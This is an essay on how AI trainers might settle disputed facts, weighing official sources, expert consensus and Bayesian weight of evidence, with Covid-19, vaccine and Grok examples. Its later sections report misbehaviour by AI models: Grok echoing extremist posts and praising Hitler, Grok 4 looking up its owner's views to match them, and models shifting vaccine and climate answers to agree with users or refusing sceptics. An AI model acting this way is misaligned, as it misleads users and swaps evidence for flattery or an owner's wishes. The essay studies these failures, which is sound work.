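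| Which department has its headquarters at the Pentagon? | America.gov answered "Department of Defense" | M-26-04 refers to the "Department of War" |

The last question is the easiest to resolve. Congress gave the department its legal name, and Trump's 2025 order authorised the other as a secondary title, so a complete answer can give both. The other questions concern facts that officials can report but not decide, so at most one of the conflicting answers is right.

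A trainer could try to rank the official sources. If the highest office came first, the president's word would be final, and the model would have to teach that fraud decided the 2020 election. Preferring the most recent statement would have replaced the CDC's old text with the new one as soon as it appeared. Other federal health pages about vaccines and autism had not yet changed that day, so two people could have found different answers to the same question on different official sites.

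Deferring to the most specialised agency works better, because the trainer then relies on statisticians for prices and climate scientists for warming. But the specialised agency for vaccines is the CDC, so a trainer following this rule would also have adopted the new text. To avoid that, the trainer would have to trust the CDC's scientists over the appointees who rewrote their page. This is a sensible choice, but it can't be based on official status, since both groups worked for the government. It depends on who has the relevant knowledge and how they reached their conclusion.

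### Comparison with China's rules

These disagreements are visible partly because the US rules are much narrower than China's. China's rules cover generative AI offered to the public on the mainland, whereas Executive Order 14319 covers only the language models that federal agencies buy. The order requires no tests or approval before a model is offered to the public, and a vendor that breaks its principles loses government business and pays for removing the system.

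The rules also differ in content. China prohibits harm to the nation's image, and a true report can violate that rule. The US order requires truthful answers to factual questions and does not ban embarrassing the government, although its hostile language about certain concepts could discourage vendors from discussing them.

Both systems, however, use vague terms and let the government judge, at least initially, whether a company has complied, so a cautious company may try to guess what officials want to hear. China's standard tests that models do not refuse too many questions, which limits how much a company can rely on refusals to avoid trouble. The US memorandum sets no such limit, so a vendor unsure whether an accurate answer will seem partisan can have its model decline to answer.

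But an American developer that gives up federal contracts can ignore the order, and journalists can report the government chatbot's errors. On launch day, Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, posted a screenshot of America.gov's statement that Biden had won in 2020 and called it "a straight answer from someone in the Trump administration".

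## Trusted sources and expert consensus as the standard

A trainer who trusts the CDC's scientists over the appointees who rewrote their page is relying on expertise instead of official rank. The trainer can turn this into a rule in two ways. One is to name trusted sources in advance, such as the WHO or a list of fact-checkers, and mark whatever they state as correct. The other is to look for expert consensus, regardless of which institution endorses it. The two rules usually lead to the same answer, but during the Covid-19 pandemic they sometimes led to different ones.

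### The argument for deference

The case for following experts runs like this:

1. On specialised questions, experts are right more often than other people.
2. A non-expert can't recheck the evidence for most of what experts claim.
3. A non-expert can still tell who the experts are and what they agree on.
4. So a non-expert will make fewer mistakes by accepting what experts agree on than by judging each question alone.

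Goldman's *Experts* (2001) defines an expert as someone who has far more true beliefs about a subject than most people and can use them to answer new questions. By this definition, experts are right more often than most people, but some people with a reputation for expertise may not qualify. Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* cites evidence that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more accurate than novices', and that experts have much the same cognitive biases. This is a serious problem for one person's forecast, but it matters less for whether HIV causes AIDS, which thousands of researchers have had decades to test.

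*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls it "extremely unpromising" for novices to settle an issue by rechecking the evidence themselves, because experts' training gives them a large advantage. This applies less clearly to a language model, which may have read more of the literature than any one expert. But the model hasn't examined the patients or run the experiments, and the people who write its answer key are usually novices on most of the subjects the key covers.

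Finding the right experts is the hardest part, because both sides of a dispute may have credentials. Goldman suggested looking at how well each side answers the other's arguments, how many other experts agree with it, its qualifications and interests, and how often it has been right before. Interests can matter a lot. In a 1999 study that Goldman cited, 38% of nonprofit-funded reports on cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of reports sponsored by drug companies.

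Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence of which experts to trust. Few people today can work out whether Santa Fe will have a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. If astronomers keep getting such predictions right, a novice can conclude that they know something, without learning astronomy. Often, though, the novice can't find out the rival experts' records, and when a disease is new, nobody has a record on it. Goldman called his own conclusion "decidedly mixed".

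### Why science can earn trust

The historian of science Naomi Oreskes argues in *Why Should We Trust Science?* that we should trust scientists because they study the world for a living and check each other's claims. She compares them to plumbers, whom we trust because of their training and experience, though a sensible customer still asks for references. Individual scientists may be foolish or corrupt, so the process deserves our trust more than any one person does, as she told Radsken in *Defending Science in a Post-fact Era*.

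In an interview for the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Why Trust Science?* (2019), Oreskes suggested that non-scientists check whether the community of experts is diverse, whether independent groups have collected different kinds of data, whether the work has gone on for some time, and whether people inside the field now agree. She thinks it may be right to withhold judgement on very new questions.

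She also argued that most famous scientific errors were never the consensus view. For example, in the late 19th century a Harvard professor of medicine, Edward Clarke, claimed that higher education would shrink women's reproductive organs. He based this on seven patients, without any measurements, and the physician Mary Putnam Jacobi pointed out the flaws at the time.

In another of her examples, though, experts seem to have broadly agreed on something false. By her account, the vast majority of physicians insisted that the contraceptive pill had no effect on mental health, and dismissed women who reported depression. If we refused to call this a consensus because it was wrong, every consensus would be right by definition, and we couldn't use consensus to judge a claim until we already knew whether the claim was true.

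### When agreement is evidence of truth

The philosopher Boaz Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, proposed such a test. Agreement is good evidence if the best explanation for it is that the experts know the answer, which he thought likely when three conditions hold together:

- Shared standards: the experts mean the same thing by their terms and accept the same kinds of evidence.
- Independent lines of evidence: different kinds of evidence appear to support the same conclusion, and nobody is suppressing evidence against it.
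- Social diversity: the people who agree differ in background, interests and funding.

The agreement reached at a 1994 United Nations conference on population may not have met the first condition. Delegates agreed on a document, but perhaps only because each could read terms such as "family planning" in their own way. By contrast, physicists who disagree about what quantum mechanics means use the same equations, so they agree about what the theory predicts.

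The need for independent evidence is clearest when people copy others' beliefs. Goldman imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Even a thousand followers' agreement adds no evidence, because they would have agreed even if the guru had been wrong. Goldman concluded that another expert's agreement counts only if that expert had some chance of noticing an error. Miller objected that scientists who depend on each other's results can divide up the work and learn more than they would alone. He therefore looked for independent evidence, but didn't require each person to be independent.

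To illustrate the third condition, Miller imagined a consensus that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer. Population studies and chemical analyses both support this claim, and no single study has an obvious flaw. Then you learn that tobacco companies paid for all of them. The evidence looks as varied as before, but the funding is now a better explanation of the agreement.

Pressure can produce agreement too. Soviet biologists accepted Trofim Lysenko's theories about heredity when dissenters risked the Gulag. In 1956 American geneticists signed a joint report on radiation that hid major disagreements about safe doses, partly because they thought the public handled uncertainty badly. A trainer reading that report would have seen a consensus and had no way to know about the dispute.

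Several biases can push expert opinion in the same direction, even without threats or a plan. For about thirty years, doctors believed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers. A prominent scientist had published an apparent refutation of the bacterial theory in 1954, accepted physiology suggested that bacteria couldn't live in the stomach, and drug companies earned more from antacids taken continuously than they would from a single course of antibiotics. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria to support the bacterial theory, and he later shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

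Miller's conditions are matters of degree and offer no guarantee, but they do rule out some shortcuts in training. For example, the majority answer from five language models is weak evidence if all five learned from the same web pages. In *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of ways to correct a model's answers after training, Huang (2026) similarly notes that several pages retrieved by a search may all derive from one article.

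### Trusted Source Alignment

In *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models*, Google researchers Bashlovkina, Kuang and colleagues (2023) defined this alignment as a model's tendency to agree with trusted publishers when a matter is controversial or uncertain. To measure it, they collected 20,871 claims that journalists had fact-checked, using only publishers that had signed the International Fact-Checking Network's code of principles and passed its yearly assessment. The publishers had judged 12,515 of the claims false and 1,710 true. The other 6,646 had mixed verdicts, so the researchers left them out of the main test.

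The test gave the model a date and a country and asked for a yes or no answer to questions such as whether scribbling on banknotes makes them invalid. Because most of the claims were false, a model that always answered "no" would have matched the fact-checkers 88% of the time. The researchers therefore averaged the model's accuracy on true claims and its accuracy on false ones, which gives such a model a score of 50%.

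| Version of Google's PaLM 2 | Accuracy on true claims (%) | Accuracy on false claims (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 5 | 96 | 51 |
| Medium | 67 | 77 | 72 |
| Largest | 83 | 77 | 80 |

The smallest model rejected nearly every claim, yet it would have scored higher than the largest model on plain accuracy, about 85% to 78%. The wording of the question also mattered. When the prompt stated a claim and asked for a short article about it, the medium model went along with about 90% of the false claims.

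Bashlovkina and colleagues treated trusted source alignment and truthfulness as overlapping but distinct, because "even trusted publishers make mistakes". They proposed relying on trusted sources when finding the truth is impractical, and wanted future versions of their test to use agreement among publishers instead of one organisation's certification. A model could score 100% on the current test by reproducing all the fact-checkers' verdicts, including the wrong ones.

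### How models choose between conflicting sources

Models that search the web have to choose between sources, and early research suggested they did this badly. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) tested models of that period on pairs of web passages that disagreed on questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. The models favoured whichever passage looked more relevant to the question and largely ignored whether it had scientific references. Adding a line saying that the text was about the question made a passage more persuasive.

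Later work found that the type of source also matters. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) invented people, buildings and events, so that no model could already know the answer, and attributed conflicting details to invented sources. Across 13 openly available models, government agencies ranked highest overall, followed by newspapers, then individuals and social media users. But repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse the preference. Extra training reduced this effect by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences.

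Both details were invented, so the experiment can't show whether trusting governments made the models more accurate. It does suggest that some models lean towards official sources before a trainer does anything, which would favour the health ministry on a question like India's death toll.

In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested whether models notice when an impressive source makes impossible claims. They showed six models a workplace discussion in which four sources gave different estimates. One source described a plausible method but sometimes reported statistics that could not be right. For example, it claimed that a survey of 2,400 customers had found a rate of 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03%. The real interval would be about 3.5 percentage points wide (2 × 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 2,400)), nearly 60 times the reported width.

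When the models reviewed this claim alone, they identified the flaw at least 95% of the time. In the discussion, five models whose reasoning the researchers could read questioned it only 12–29% of the time, and often trusted the source even when they did. Adding impossible statistics to the description of the method increased the source's influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones, averaged over three subjects.

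Telling the models to check the statistics made some of them trust valid figures less too, and Pradhan and Goley concluded that prompting produced only blanket scepticism. Their results are slightly more encouraging. With a detailed checklist, Claude Opus 4.5's reliance on the impossible statistics fell by 0.39, on a scale where 1 means following the source completely, while its reliance on valid ones fell by only 0.18. For GPT-5.4, the falls were 0.22 and 0.04. But the checklist named the exact errors to look for, which a trainer would rarely know in advance.

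Teaching models to prefer sources that look authoritative would therefore reinforce a habit some of them already have, without teaching them to check whether a source's numbers make sense.

### Covid-19 as a test

In May 2020 YouTube published a policy that banned videos contradicting medical information about Covid-19 from the WHO or local health authorities. It was a rule for removing videos, not for training models, but it used trusted sources in the same way as an answer key would. Some of the claims that this rule and similar ones affected have held up much better than others:

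| Claim | What a trusted source told the public | What the evidence supports now |
|---|---|---|
| The virus spreads through the air | WHO, March 2020: it is not airborne | True |
| Masks protect healthy people in public | WHO, April 2020: no evidence that they do | Good masks filter the virus, but the effect of public mask-wearing on infections is disputed |
| The virus escaped from a laboratory | WHO-convened study, March 2021: "extremely unlikely" | Unsettled |
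| Ivermectin is an effective treatment | WHO, March 2021: use it only in trials | False, as large trials found no meaningful benefit |

The airborne error came directly from deferring to one institution. As worded, YouTube's rule would have covered a May 2020 video explaining that the virus could drift across a room. The WHO softened its position that July but did not plainly call the virus airborne until late 2021. Its chief scientist, Soumya Swaminathan, later said the WHO should have done this much earlier.

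Looking for a consensus would have worked better here. The scientists who publicly challenged the WHO that summer included specialists in how particles move through air, while the WHO had relied heavily on experts in hospital infection control. Because the relevant fields were divided, the right answer in spring 2020 was that experts disagreed.

Another weakness of this standard is that authorities can disagree, as they did about masks. When YouTube published its policy, the CDC was recommending cloth face coverings in public, but the WHO saw no evidence that masks protected healthy people there. Almost any definite statement about masks contradicted one authority or the other. The WHO changed its advice in June, and YouTube later banned claims that masks don't work.

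In April 2021 YouTube removed a video in which scientists from Harvard, Stanford and Oxford told Florida's governor that children did not need masks. The CDC recommended masks from age two, while the WHO advised against requiring them for children aged five and under. A large trial in Bangladesh later found about 11% fewer symptomatic infections in villages given surgical masks, and no clear effect in villages given cloth ones. YouTube had treated the disputed question of how much masks help as settled.

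Bashlovkina and colleagues used "Did COVID-19 leak from a lab?" as an example of a question for trusted sources, but those sources had already changed their positions on the related claim that the virus was man-made. The fact-checker PolitiFact gave a version of that claim its worst rating in September 2020, then withdrew the verdict in May 2021 because the claim had become more widely disputed. Facebook began removing such claims in February 2021 and stopped that May. People often confused the man-made claim with a laboratory leak, which could also involve a natural virus that researchers had collected.

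The early scientific agreement had warning signs that a novice could have noticed. In February 2020, only weeks into the outbreak, 27 scientists published a statement in The Lancet condemning "conspiracy theories" that COVID-19 did not have a natural origin. The statement declared no competing interests, but its organiser, Peter Daszak, led a group that had funded research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The journal published a fuller disclosure in 2021. The statement did badly on Goldman's test of interests, and the question was too new for a consensus on it to pass Oreskes's checklist.

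None of this shows that the virus came from a laboratory. Many of the earliest known cases clustered around a Wuhan market that sold live animals. In a 2024 survey by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, 168 experts gave a natural origin an average probability of 77% and a research accident 21%. A WHO advisory group reported in June 2025 that most of the available evidence pointed to animals, but that it couldn't exclude a laboratory accident because China had not shared the data it requested. By contrast, the CIA favoured a laboratory origin with low confidence in January 2025, and that April a White House web page presented the leak as the true origin. A model that followed the US government's position would have first had too little confidence in a leak and then too much.

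YouTube dropped its remaining Covid-specific rules in December 2024. In September 2025 its parent company, Alphabet, told a congressional committee that creators banned under the old rules could apply to return. These changes are weak evidence about who had been right, because the company was under political pressure both when it had the rules and when it dropped them, and the new policy covered false claims about miracle cures as well as reasonable doubts about masks.

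### Are experts' mistakes a reason to ignore them?

The argument for deferring to experts is that people who follow them make fewer mistakes than people who don't, even though experts are sometimes wrong. These cases alone therefore don't show that models shouldn't defer to experts at all. To judge that, we have to compare the experts' errors with the errors of those who ignored them.

Rejecting expert consensus has contributed to many deaths. Researchers at Harvard estimated that more than 330,000 people died between 2000 and 2005 because South Africa's government, whose president doubted that HIV causes AIDS, delayed effective drugs. The health research organisation KFF estimated that vaccination could have prevented about 234,000 Covid deaths in the United States between June 2021 and March 2022. Some of those people may have lacked access to a vaccine or good advice, but many had rejected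 what health authorities told them.

Famous cases also give a misleading impression of how often dissenters are right. Oreskes told Radsken that renegades are sometimes right, but "most of the time they are just renegades". People remember Marshall because he turned out to be right, and forget most of the doctors who promoted useless cures.

A model also can't easily pick out the experts' mistakes without rejecting much of what they get right. Suppose experts make 1,000 statements, of which 950 are true, and a model overrides any it finds suspicious. Even a fairly good judge that catches 40 of the 50 false statements and wrongly rejects only 10% of the true ones would correct 40 errors and introduce 95. To come out ahead, it would have to reject fewer than 40 of the true statements, or about 4%. In Pradhan and Goley's experiment, models asked to review statistical claims one at a time criticised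 every valid claim.

This supports deference as a starting point, but the comparison leaves out a third option besides repeating the WHO and contradicting it. In April 2020, a model could have reported that the WHO denied airborne spread, that the question was only months old, and that specialists disagreed. That answer would have avoided the WHO's error without requiring the model to know more than the WHO did.

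Oreskes adds that when uncertainty remains, people should compare the risk of ignoring a true claim with the risk of acting on a false one. This is good advice about what to do. Opening a window carries little risk, so it made sense to do it before anyone had proved that the virus was airborne. But the fact that a precaution is low-risk doesn't make the claim behind it more likely to be true. A model can recommend opening the window and still be honest about how uncertain the science is. If an answer key marks the claim as certain because that might persuade more people to act, it trains the model to overstate what anyone knows.

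## The weight of evidence as the standard

Under the weight-of-evidence standard, a model that reports both the WHO's denial of airborne spread and the specialists' objections should also estimate how likely airborne spread was, with confidence that matches the evidence. An authority's statement is part of that evidence and can be very strong, but its strength depends on what the authority would have said if the facts had been different.

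The standard applies only to facts that authorities report, not to those they create.

### How far a statement should move a belief

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. In odds form, for a claim X and an agency that states X:

odds of X afterwards = odds of X before × (chance the agency says X if X is true ÷ chance it says X if X is false)

The ratio in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Odds of 9 to 1 correspond to a probability of 9 in 10.

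Suppose a model starts with odds of 1 to 1 that X is true. An agency then says X, and it says this 90% of the time when X is true and 10% of the time when X is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9, so the odds become 9 to 1 and the model should be 90% confident in X.

A second agency says X 95% of the time whether X is true or false. Its likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.95 = 1, so the model should stay at 50%. The agency's announcement is not evidence for X, even though this agency announces true claims more reliably than the first one does and would have an impressive list of correct announcements.

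Statements from the same agency can also deserve different weights. A ministry might call its policy a success 99% of the time when the policy worked and 80% of the time when it failed. An announcement of success would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.99 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.24, and would raise a 50% belief that the policy worked to only 55%. An admission of failure would have a ratio of 0.20 ÷ 0.01 = 20 in favour of failure, and would raise a 50% belief that the policy failed to 95%. A rule of always trusting or always ignoring the ministry would misjudge one of these statements.

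Deference is a special case of this calculation. Suppose the laboratory is right 95 times in 100 and the doctor 70 times, and their errors are unrelated. If they disagree, the odds in the laboratory's favour are (0.95 ÷ 0.05) × (0.30 ÷ 0.70), or about 8 to 1. The doctor should accept the laboratory's result, as Zagzebski's account of authority implies, but with 89% confidence. If they agree, confidence should rise to about 98%. A doctor who simply replaced their own view with the laboratory's would give the same diagnosis in both cases but miss this difference in confidence.

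### When the model is wrong about the agency

All of this depends on judging the agency correctly. Suppose a model mistakes the second agency for the first. Each time the agency says X, the model becomes 90% confident in X when it should have stayed at 50%. Over 200 such questions, half of them with X true, the agency would say X 190 times and be right 95 times, so the model would be 90% confident in answers that are right half the time.

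A model can also make the opposite mistake. If it wrongly thinks a reliable agency would say X whether or not it was true, it will stay only 50% confident in claims that are true nine times in ten.

A model that cannot determine which kind of agency it is dealing with can average over the possibilities. If it gives each kind a 50% chance, it should assign a 92.5% probability to the agency stating X when X is true and 52.5% when X is false. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.8, so the agency's statement raises the probability of X from 50% to 64%.

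The CDC's page on vaccines and autism illustrates this. Suppose a model assigns a 1% probability to the claim that vaccines cause autism, based on the large studies, and then encounters the text that Kennedy ordered for the page. If the model estimates a 90% chance that he would have ordered such a text if the claim were true and an 80% chance if it were false, its probability for the claim should rise to about 1.1%. If it mistook the text for the work of an independent agency, and treated the text as nine times as likely to appear if the claim were true as if it were false, the probability would rise to about 8%. That would be a serious error, but the model would still rate the claim very unlikely because the earlier evidence still counts.

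The same reasoning applies to India's death toll. A health ministry that wants to look competent would probably reject a high estimate whether or not it was right, so its objection to the WHO's figure deserves little weight. The registration data came from the same government but deserve much more weight, because local offices recorded those deaths for other purposes and the total undermines the ministry's position.

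The percentages in these examples are invented. A real model would have to estimate them, mainly from past cases where the truth later came out. Each estimate also has to be based on the same kind of statement as the one in dispute, because a weather service with an excellent record on rainfall may be much less reliable about whether it warned people in time.

### Scoring stated confidence

A grader who marks answers right or wrong can't train a model well when the correct answer is a level of confidence. Forecasters have long used a better method. In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed scoring a forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, so a forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Another method, the logarithmic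 score, takes minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

Both rules are proper, which means that forecasters get the best average score by stating what they believe. If someone believes X has probability q and states p, their expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its slope with respect to p is 2(p − q), which is zero only when p equals q. For a forecaster who is 70% confident, and right to be, the averages come out like this:

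| Stated confidence | Average Brier score | Average logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.693 |
| 70% | 0.210 | 0.611 |
| 99% | 0.294 | 1.389 |
| 100% | 0.300 | Infinite |

The Brier and logarithmic rules both penalize hedging at 50% and bluffing. They differ most in how they treat false certainty. A forecaster who says "100%" and is wrong can recover under the Brier rule, but under the logarithmic rule that single forecast makes the average score infinitely bad, however good the later forecasts are.

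With either rule, though, someone still has to decide whether the claim is true and enter a 1 or a 0. If a trainer takes that number from an official answer key that lists X as true, the Brier score for an answer of p is always (1 − p)², and the best answer is 100% whatever the model believes about X. If the model isn't sure what the key contains and thinks there is an 80% chance that it lists X as true, the best answer is 80%. A proper scoring rule rewards an honest forecast of whatever decides the score. If that is a ministry rather than a measurement such as a thermometer reading, the model is rewarded for predicting what the ministry will say.

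Scoring rules therefore can't determine how many people died in India or where Covid-19 came from. A trainer can use them on settled questions and hope that the model carries the habit over to open ones. That seems reasonable, but it is an assumption, and it is hardest to check on disputed questions, where it matters most.

### What the developers ask for

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which guides the training of Anthropic's Claude models, comes closest to writing this standard down. It asks for calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and sound reasoning, even where this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". The document says Claude should disagree with experts when it has good reason to, and it counts deliberately vague answers meant to avoid controversy as a breach of honesty. In late November 2026, Anthropic's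 web version still described the document as the "final authority" on the company's vision for Claude.

That wording doesn't favour disagreement, since a calibrated model agrees with an agency when the evidence supports it. But Askell and colleagues don't explain how much weight an agency's statement should get, or what counts as a good reason to disagree with experts. They leave that to Claude's judgment, in line with their general preference for judgment over fixed rules.

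OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version on 29 October 2026, with honesty and transparency among its five core values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. This definition covers honesty and calibration, but it doesn't cover which source a model should believe when reputable ones conflict.

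An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from February 2025, had a principle headed "Assume an objective point of view", under which models should make clear when a view conflicts with well-established evidence. The blogger Mowshowitz discussed this principle in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the new version similar in philosophy to the old one. Disputed facts are difficult cases, and Mowshowitz's main new complaint was that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do when a case is difficult.

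xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began publishing the standing instructions for its chatbot Grok in May 2025. They told Grok to be extremely sceptical and added: "You do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media." Read literally, Anthropic could have written that sentence, since nobody weighing evidence defers blindly. But a version from July 2025 also told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. This assigns a low weight to a whole class of sources in advance, whatever their records. A weight-of-evidence standard would let a newspaper with a good record on a subject earn a high likelihood ratio.

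None of these documents shows how a model behaves. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, OpenAI said that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports scores in the mid-to-high 80s for later GPT-5 models on OpenAI's own test of how well its models follow an earlier version of the Spec. That test covers everything from conflicting instructions to writing style, so a high score is weak evidence of how models handle disputed facts.

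### Grok in 2025

Grok had instructions to seek the truth, and its owner, Elon Musk, had strong views about what was true. In February 2025 users found an instruction in its prompt to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had added the instruction without approval, and the company removed it. In Bayesian terms, the instruction gave every such source a likelihood ratio of 1, however accurate the source was.

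On 14 May Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI said someone had changed the prompt without authorisation to make Grok give a particular response on a political topic. The company started publishing Grok's prompts after the incident.

The next dispute, in June, involved Musk directly. A user asked whether the left or the right had been more violent in the United States since 2016, and Grok answered that right-wing violence had been more frequent and more deadly. Musk replied, without citing figures, that this was "objectively false", that Grok was repeating what the established media said, and that he was working on it. In most published counts at the time, right-wing attackers had killed more people, though the result depends on which attacks researchers include and how they classify the attackers.

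A few days later Musk announced a plan to use a new version of Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors, and then to retrain the model on the result. He also asked X users for "divisive facts" to use in the training. Training text does contain errors, but deleting them requires a standard for what counts as an error. Musk had just rejected an answer about political violence that cited evidence, and he offered no evidence against it.

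In early July xAI told Grok not to shy away from claims that are "politically incorrect, as long as they are well substantiated". On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted the instruction and later blamed outdated code, live for about 16 hours, that had made Grok echo the views in users' posts, including extremist ones. The instruction may therefore have had little to do with Grok's posts. Requiring claims to be well substantiated is still a good condition, but it didn't help here because it works only if the model can identify which claims meet it.

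Users of Grok 4, released the same week, noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's own posts before answering questions about subjects such as Israel and the Palestinians. According to xAI, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, so it looked for the company's or Musk's to match them. The company then told Grok to base its answers on independent analysis instead of the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. If this explanation is right, Grok treated its owner as the authority without being told to.

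In *@GROKSET*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected 182,707 public conversations on X involving Grok between March and early October 2025. Users often asked it to settle political arguments, such as those about elections, the war in Ukraine and vaccine safety. One user asked whether the CDC was a reliable source. Grok answered that the agency had a strong record but that inconsistent messages during the pandemic had reduced some people's trust. The question was sensible, but the loss of trust is weak evidence that the CDC was unreliable. Its reliability depends on how often it had been wrong, and people can lose trust in an agency that was right.

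### Six systems on vaccine safety

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) gives a better idea of Grok's ordinary behaviour than the incidents on X, which show Grok at its worst, and compares it with other models. In the experiment, scripted users chatted with six AI systems. Some users first revealed a view on vaccine safety, from strongly sceptical to strongly accepting of the evidence, while others revealed none. Each user then asked about vaccine safety and pressed twice for a direct answer. With 50 conversations for each system and type of user, and three answers in each conversation, this produced 5,400 answers.

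GPT-5.5 scored the answers from 0 (anti-vaccine) to 10 (vaccines are safe and effective, which is the scientific consensus).

| System | Average score, user with no stated view | Change in score per step towards an accepting user | Answers refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.80 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.44 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 6.98 | 0.70 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 10.00 | 0.24 | 0 |
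| Mistral Small 3.2 | 9.62 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 10.00 | 0.61 | 9 |

The first column of scores measures agreement with a consensus that the study fixed in advance, so the scores reflect expert consensus at least as much as the weight of evidence. The two agree closely on vaccines, but an accurate answer that dwells on rare side effects could still score below 10. A score of 8.44 therefore doesn't necessarily indicate a worse answer than a score of 10.

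The second column is more informative because it doesn't depend on the answer key. The evidence about vaccines is the same whoever asks. A stranger's opinion adds hardly any evidence (its likelihood ratio is close to 1), since people hold both views whether or not vaccines are safe. A model that follows the evidence should therefore give a sceptic and a believer the same assessment, even if it explains it differently. Grok's assessment moved by about 2.8 points on a ten-point scale over the four steps between the two extremes, so it can't have been accurate for everybody, whatever the truth about vaccines. Its answers averaged 5.21 for strong sceptics and 3.71 for moderate ones.

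Gemma, an openly available Google model, shifted its answers almost as much, but it also declined to answer strong sceptics 47% of the time, compared with at most 5% for anyone else. The answers it did give strong sceptics still averaged about 8.

Claude's zero means that it treated sceptics and believers alike, but its assessment did change once a user had expressed any view at all, and the study doesn't explain why. Its answers to users with a stated view averaged at least 9.87 over all three turns. Even if every second and third answer scored 10, the first answers must have averaged at least 9.6, compared with 8.44 for users who had revealed nothing.

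Grok showed the same weakness on climate change. When users stated no view, it scored 9.64, close to the consensus. But it sided outright with sceptical users in 22–31% of its answers to them, describing the warming as mostly natural and the threat as exaggerated.

The study can't show that Musk is to blame for these results. Timoneda reached Grok through xAI's interface for programmers, which may not use the instructions published for the bot on X. Models can also learn to agree with users because human raters prefer agreeable answers. The climate result counts against the idea that Musk controlled every answer, since he would then have no need for the answer to vary with the user. The vaccine scores also come from a single judge, which was one of the six systems.

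### Can models judge evidence well enough?

Grok's answers to sceptics give some support to the objection that models weigh evidence too poorly for this standard to work. So does Pradhan and Goley's finding that models that could spot impossible statistics in isolation mostly didn't challenge them in a discussion.

But a model's own reading of the evidence also has an error rate, and the standard requires the model to allow for it. Suppose a model that is right 70% of the time disagrees with experts who are right 95% of the time. The numbers are the same as for the doctor and the laboratory, so the model should side with the experts at 89% confidence. A model with weak judgment will mostly defer to experts if it follows the evidence about its own reliability.

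A serious danger is that the model will overrate itself. If it is right 70% of the time but believes it is right 98% of the time, it will give its own view a likelihood ratio of 49 against the experts' 19. It will then overrule them with 72% confidence, though its real chance of being right is 11%. Developers can measure how much the model overrates itself by scoring its confidence on questions with known answers before they let it disagree with anyone.

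A different standard would also require judgment. A model told to follow trusted sources still has to decide which source covers the question and what to do when two of them disagree, as the WHO and the CDC did about masks.

### Does the standard reward contrarians?

If developers praise a model for disagreeing with officials "when it has good reason to", the model might learn to disagree because disagreeing looks independent. Instructions like xAI's could make this worse.

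Scoring rules push the other way. Take an agency whose statements are true 90% of the time, and suppose the model can't tell which ones are false:

| Confidence the model gives every statement | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| 100% (complete trust) | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.09 |
| 50% (no trust) | 0.25 |
| 10% (contrarian) | 0.73 |

The contrarian does terribly. Complete trust does almost as well as the calibrated answer, so the result supports deferring to a good agency unless the model can recognise some of the agency's errors. But under the logarithmic rule, complete trust is the worst policy, because the first false statement brings an infinite penalty.

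The figures assume that the test questions fairly sample what the agency says. Trainers who want to teach independence will be tempted to use famous official mistakes, such as the WHO's denial of airborne spread. On a test of only these mistakes, the contrarian scores 0.01 and the calibrated model 0.81, and training would teach the model to distrust everything officials say. To avoid this, a trainer could draw questions from everything an agency stated in a given year, including the many dull statements that turned out to be correct.

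### Who checks the developer?

The objection that Grok's history supports best is that this standard only shifts the authority to decide what is true from a ministry, which holds it under the official standard, to the developer. Someone at the company writes the principles, chooses the training questions, decides which of them are settled and picks the model that grades the answers, even if the company calls these decisions the weight of evidence.

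Developers can also change their decisions quietly. Timoneda put the same questions about abortion to Grok 3 in February 2026 and to Grok 4.3 in July. The average position barely changed if refusals counted as neutral (5.10 and 4.72 on a ten-point scale). But the older version's answers moved towards both liberal and conservative users, while the newer version's moved only towards conservatives. Whether abortion should be legal is a question of values, so neither version was wrong about the evidence. Outsiders could easily miss such a change, and nobody can repeat the comparison because Grok 3 is no longer available.

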